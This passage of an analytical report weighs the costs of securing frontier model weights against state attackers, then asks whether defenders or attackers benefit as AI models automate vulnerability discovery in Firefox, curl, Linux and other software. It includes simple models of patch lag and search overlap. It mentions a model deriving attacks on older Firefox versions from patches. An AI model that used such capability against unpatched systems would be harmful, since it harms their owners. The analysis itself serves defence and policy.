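The rules that protect the enclave also slow the people who work on the model. They have to wait for tests and a signature before their code can access the weights, and they can't use the internet, wireless devices or video calls in the rooms where they work. No one has published a measurement of how much this would slow research. A lab could measure it by putting one of two similar teams under the rules for a few months and comparing how many experiments each completes.

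Training across several sites may become impossible, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. At 1 megabit a second, each terabyte would take 93 days to send. Thiergart and colleagues raise the idea of carrying the updates between sites on drives once a day. Moving a terabyte this way averages 93 megabits a second, but training methods normally exchange updates far more often. The alternative is to put all the chips for a training run in one building, which requires a site with enough land and power.

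A lab that takes on these burdens alone may fall behind one that doesn't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group behind the draft standard, presents productivity and national competitiveness as things that level 5 has to preserve. The group wants labs to prepare now, without switching everything on, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo goes further and calls for a national sprint.

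Sceptics doubt that anyone can keep a file in daily use away from a top-priority state operation for years. The record gives them some support. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies, which spend heavily on security, have suffered severe breaches. An attacker also needs only one developer to fail. If five companies hold similar models and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping its weights for two years, the chance that all five do is

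0.9^5 ≈ 59%.

The draft standard leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, and whether suitable chips will exist in time. It would have labs certify their own buildings, but also leaves open whether this provides meaningful assurance.

Labs therefore seem unlikely to reach full level 5 by 2028, at least without a government's help. But some of the most useful measures do not depend on those answers. A lab can already cut the number of people and machines with access to the weights, require two approvals and cap outgoing traffic from its research systems. RAND places hardware output limits at level 4, and they would slow a criminal group as much as a state. Chip security features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them in 2028 has to settle the requirements with its suppliers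 about now.

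## Whether defenders gain as both sides automate

A frontier AI company can pay for most of these defences, but volunteer projects and rural water works cannot. They face attackers whose tools keep improving, though they can use similar tools to find and repair their own flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published with Firefox 150 in April 2026, predicts that defenders will come out ahead. Mozilla argues that nobody could previously hope to find every flaw, so defenders aimed to make exploits too expensive for all but the richest attackers. With AI, it writes, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

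The argument needs four premises:

1. Useful vulnerabilities are finite, and few enough for defenders to use them up.
2. Defenders can search their own code before attackers do, and more thoroughly.
3. Repairs reach users before attackers exploit the flaws.
4. New code adds fewer vulnerabilities than defenders remove.

### Sparse or dense

Any program has a finite number of flaws, so the benefit of fixing them depends on what share people can find and fix. In a 2014 article in *The Atlantic*, Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing five vulnerabilities halves an attacker's options in a program that has ten, but barely changes them in a program that has 10,000.

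Eric Rescorla examined public vulnerability records in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) and found little evidence that discovery slows as a program ages. If programs contain so many flaws that finding some barely depletes the supply, Rescorla argued, hunting for them may not be worth the effort, because each disclosure also alerts attackers. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter were more hopeful in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws present from the start did fall, but slowly, with the median flaw surviving for at least 2.6 years.

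The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was 27 years old, so it was in the system for most of the period that study covered. Reports were falling because people were running out of flaws they knew how to find, and they did not know how to find this one.

### Firefox and curl

Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 after a search with Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after a search with Mythos Preview. Most of the 271 were presumably already there during the earlier search, because the two versions share most of their code. The number of flaws found in the first search was therefore a poor guide to how many remained.

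Mozilla still expects the flaws to run out. It says an elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview found, and that Firefox's modular design, which lets people reason about its parts, limits how strange a bug can be. That is a reason to expect familiar kinds of flaws, but it doesn't show how many there are.

Six months later, models were still finding security flaws in Firefox. Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws found with OpenAI's tools, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model, had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the browser, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). The two counts may overlap.

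The drop from 271 to 167 doesn't show that Firefox is running out of flaws. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Firefox has released new versions more often since September, so each one contains fewer weeks of fixes, which lowers the count per version. Mozilla also now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw it finds itself, instead of grouping them under one CVE, which raises the number of CVEs.

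The results for curl, a data-transfer program and library with more than 20 billion installations, look more like a shrinking supply of bugs. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, reports that other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities over the previous eight to ten months. Mythos then examined 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug, leaving one low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg thinks new bugs are slowly getting harder to find because the earlier tools found the easy ones.

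But more reports came in while Stenberg was still drafting the post, in which he wrote, "We have not reached the end of this yet." According to Fort in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the project had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication after the Mythos scan. Unless most of the 12 are in newer code, the scan missed them. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing tool and has an interest in pointing this out. AISLE also found three more flaws in the operating system FreeBSD after Anthropic had searched it with Mythos and the developers had fixed what that search found.

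### Forecasts from Talos and Torvalds

Dontje expects the number of new vulnerabilities to level off and then decline, once software makers have fixed the backlog of bugs in old code and use AI to check new code as they write it. The forecast draws on earlier surges, which came when researchers learned to look for a new class of bug. The comparison is reasonable, but models keep improving, and each stronger one could start another surge.

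Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, has changed tone over the autumn. In August, he called oversized test releases part of a "new normal", according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. On 8 November, he said the lead developer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs, had told him that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds added that most other areas had not reached that point, but that the situation "may" be starting to improve (Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026)).

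The news site The Register took this to mean that the worst may be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The evidence doesn't establish that, because fixes can outpace reports and shrink the queue of known bugs when developers work faster, even if reports keep coming at the same rate. OpenAI had published its 948 kernel flaws only four days earlier.

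The size of kernel releases is no better a measure. The first test version of Linux 7.4 was the largest ever, but much of it came from automated edits. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) says developers may also have hurried to get their work in because they expect 7.4 to get long-term support.

### Depletion, or the limit of the model

When repeated searches of a program find fewer new flaws each time, there may be few flaws left, or many that current models cannot find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and today's best model can find 300 of them. Its first search finds 200, its second 70 and its third 20. A program with only 300 flaws would produce the same figures. If the next model can find 800 of the 1,000 flaws, including those 300, it can find 510 that the earlier searches missed.

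Comparing two independent searches gives a better estimate of the total number of flaws. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If one search finds 100 flaws and another finds 60, 20 of which were also in the first, then the first search found about a third of all the flaws, so the total is about 300.

There is a rough figure of this kind for Linux. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws OpenAI's system found. If the searches were independent, other people had publicly discussed only about a third of the flaws such a system can find. The real share is probably lower, because easy flaws turn up in every search and inflate the overlap. The estimate also excludes flaws that no current model can find.

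A more direct test would separate old code from new, as Ozment and Schechter did. Mozilla could have each new model search only the parts of Firefox that have not changed since April, except for bug fixes. If a much stronger model found almost no vulnerabilities there, that would be good evidence of depletion.

### Who gets to search first

Defenders have some advantages in finding flaws. They can examine a program before anyone else has it, they have its tests and its designers, and for closed software only they have the source code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses Gemini to automate finding, sorting and patching flaws. Mozilla adds that attackers used to benefit because people could find bugs that machines couldn't, so an attacker could spend months of skilled work on one bug that the defender's tools would never catch. Cheap, thorough automated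 searching narrows the gap between what machines and people can find.

Attackers can read open-source code just as defenders can, so its defenders depend more on getting the best models first. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Early access gives defenders a temporary advantage. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warned that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare", and AISI's estimate for open-weight models suggests that the advantage lasts four to seven months.

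### A thousand vulnerabilities

Suppose a program has 1,000 findable vulnerabilities and attackers find 600 of them at random. If defenders independently find and fix 60 percent of the 1,000 first, that includes 60 percent of the attackers' 600, so attackers keep 240. If defenders find and fix 95 percent, attackers keep 30. Defenders who find about 1.6 times as many flaws leave attackers an eighth as many, because the share they miss falls from 40 percent to 5 percent.

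The table changes one condition at a time, except where it says otherwise.

| Conditions | Defenders find 60% | Defenders find 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent searches, all repairs installed at once | 240 | 30 |
| Least possible overlap between the searches | 400 | 50 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 0 | 0 |
| One repair in five not installed | 312 | 144 |
| One in five not installed, and attackers learn from every patch | 360 | 220 |
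| 200 new vulnerabilities that defenders have not searched for | 360 | 150 |

Defenders benefit from finding the same flaws as attackers, because a flaw that attackers would never find does no harm. Defenders who find 600 flaws could in theory remove every one that the attackers know, or waste 400 of their repairs on flaws the attackers would have missed. In practice, searches probably overlap more than chance would predict. AISLE and Anthropic found the same flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, which AISLE reported 63 days earlier, and two teams reported the main PHP flaw on the same day. Defenders therefore gain from using the same models as attackers, although a careful attacker might pick a different one.

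When the average machine lacks a fifth of its repairs, excellent defenders do little better than mediocre ones whose repairs are installed immediately. Such a backlog is realistic. If 950 repairs came out evenly over a year and owners installed them with a median delay of 43 days, the average machine would lack about 160 of them, or 17 percent, at any moment. With a fifth missing, attackers could still use 144 of the flaws they had found. They could also learn of other flaws by reading the patches, which brings the total to 220.

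This is an upper limit because it assumes attackers can learn from every patch, but models are moving towards that. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has seen signs that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 can use a Firefox patch to work out an attack on older versions. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. That assumption is much safer for Firefox, which updates itself on most people's computers, than for a factory controller.

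### Flaws in new code

In the table's last row, attackers find 120 of the 200 new flaws. If defenders check the new code before release and catch 95 percent of its flaws, attackers find six. The result therefore depends on how much new code people write, how many flaws it contains and how well defenders check it.

Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports that the period for adding features to Linux 7.4 brought a record 19,671 commits (recorded sets of changes), and that the kernel's source now has 41.6 million lines. Some of those commits are repairs. In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, code added or changed after the study's starting point made up 39 percent of the final system, and 38 percent of the reported vulnerabilities were introduced in that same period. New code was about as flawed as old code, even in a project known for its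 care.

AI review may improve on that record. The curl developers have AI tools comment on each proposed change, alongside human reviewers, and Stenberg says these tools regularly catch problems, though some bugs still get through. But Mozilla warns that if AI writes so much of a program that people can no longer understand it, bugs may become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. The premise that defenders remove more flaws than they add is plausible for a project like curl, which checks every change, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for software as a whole.

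### Attackers first, defenders later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that, in simple models of land invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough. This is a general reason why the advantage could change sides.

A simplified version for software takes one line. If each side independently finds a share *p* of *N* vulnerabilities, and defenders fix theirs first, attackers keep

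*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If there are 1,000 vulnerabilities and each side finds 10 percent of them, attackers have 90 that the defenders missed. That number rises to 250 when each side finds 50 percent, then falls to 90 at 90 percent and about ten at 99 percent. Most of what attackers find is new to the defenders when both sides find few flaws, but defenders have usually fixed those flaws already when both sides find nearly all of them. Anthropic expects a similar pattern, with a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, followed by one in which important code is much harder to attack.

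Ten vulnerabilities may still be enough for an attacker. Both sides would have to find about 99.9 percent of vulnerabilities before the expected number known only to attackers fell below one. The formula also assumes that both sides find the same share. If attackers find 99 percent while defenders find only 50 percent, attackers would have 495 that defenders missed.

A more basic objection is that *N* may not stay fixed. The jump from 22 to 271 in Firefox suggests that a better model finds flaws that earlier models could not, as well as more of those they could. If both sides have found 90 percent of the first 1,000 flaws when a new model makes another 1,000 findable, they are back at the beginning of the curve for the new ones. If such models arrive often enough, defenders might spend years in the part of the curve that favours attackers. They reach the later part only if new models stop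 uncovering many more flaws, or if defenders get each model long enough before attackers do to search with it and install the repairs.

The model also leaves out break-ins that need no software flaw, such as those using stolen passwords. It gives a good reason to expect that defenders will eventually benefit from more searching for flaws, but it doesn't show when.

### Defenders who cannot keep up

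Defenders are not equally placed to benefit from automation. Large cloud firms own their code, run it themselves and can afford to search it with every new model. They also often use code written by volunteer projects, which have far fewer people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

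More reports don't help a small team unless someone else does part of the work. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which more than 30 projects have joined, a security engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it. In its first five-day sprint, the programme found hundreds of issues and had dozens of patches accepted. Even well-staffed projects are short of reviewers. Lorenzo Stoakes, a Linux kernel developer employed by the chip designer Arm, announced in November that he would mostly stop reviewing code outside his own areas. AI-related work had grown from something he saw once a week to half of what he saw in review.

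A small utility usually writes none of its own software, so it depends on its suppliers to find the flaws and on a few staff to install the repairs. Return to the program with 1,000 vulnerabilities, and suppose its maker finds and fixes 95 percent, while attackers learn from every patch. The number of flaws that attackers can use on a given machine is then

30 + 950 × *s*,

where *s* is the share of repairs that the machine lacks.

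| Machine | Repairs missing | Usable vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud server that gets patches almost at once | 2% | 49 |
| Office server with a typical delay | 20% | 220 |
| Utility's server, patched only at a shutdown every two years | 50% on average | 505 |
| Device that never gets updates | 100% | 980 |

If only the attackers had searched, they would have had 600 usable flaws on every machine. The maker's search therefore helps owners who install more than 40 percent of the repairs and harms those who install fewer. The device without updates ends up with 380 more usable flaws than if the maker had not searched. In practice, attackers don't build exploits for most patches, so the harm is smaller, but it falls on the owners least able to respond.

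When abandoned software contains a library that someone else still maintains, each repair to the library shows attackers a flaw in the old software. If nobody maintains any of the code, attackers have no patches to learn from, but they can search it with new models, and no defender will fix what they find. The software's owners can only replace it, switch it off or isolate it.

A small utility would get faster patches by moving to a service run by a large firm, which is often sensible for email or billing. But the move would also make the utility dependent on a few shared systems, and it would not help secure the controllers in the pumping station.

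### The case for the attackers

The pessimistic argument starts from Galois's point that defenders need to find every bug, while an attacker needs only one. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,270 for each flaw it found and patched. If every flaw cost the same, an attacker who stopped at the first would pay about a thousandth of what the defender paid.

Attackers can also automate more of their work than defenders can. A failed exploit usually wastes only a little computing, so attackers can let a model try again without checking what it does. Defenders still need people to test and review patches, because a bad patch can cause an outage. As models get faster, these human steps take up a growing share of the defenders' time, while attackers have few such steps.

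With each new model, defenders who have just finished one round of repairs have to search for flaws again, and they publish more patches for attackers to study. Even if defenders find most of the flaws first every time, many machines may remain vulnerable because their owners fall further behind with each round. This can happen even if the number of vulnerabilities is finite, as long as better models keep arriving faster than the slowest owners can patch.

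For well-designed software, the cost comparison is weaker than it looks. An intruder who wants to break out of Firefox normally has to combine a flaw in the code that displays web pages with another in the sandbox around it. If defenders cut the number of usable flaws in each part from 240 to 30, the number of possible pairs falls from 57,600 to 900. The attacker still needs only one working pair, but has a sixty-fourth as many to choose from. Fort similarly argues that defenders can stop an attack without knowing its plan by removing the flaws it would have combined. This reasoning does not apply to machines that an outsider can take over with a single flaw.

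The need for human checking is harder to address. Companies that control both the code and its installation, as browser makers largely do, can shorten these steps the most, and utilities can shorten them the least.

So far, exploitation has grown more slowly than discovery, which counts against the most pessimistic forecasts. Mozilla's prediction is plausible for Firefox and similar software, though the flaws found in October and November show that it has not come true yet. The pessimists have a stronger case for machines that rarely or never get patches, and more thorough searches strengthen it further. Companies that pay for large searches of shared code therefore have reason to pay to get the fixes installed too, starting with the owners whom the searches would otherwise leave worse off.
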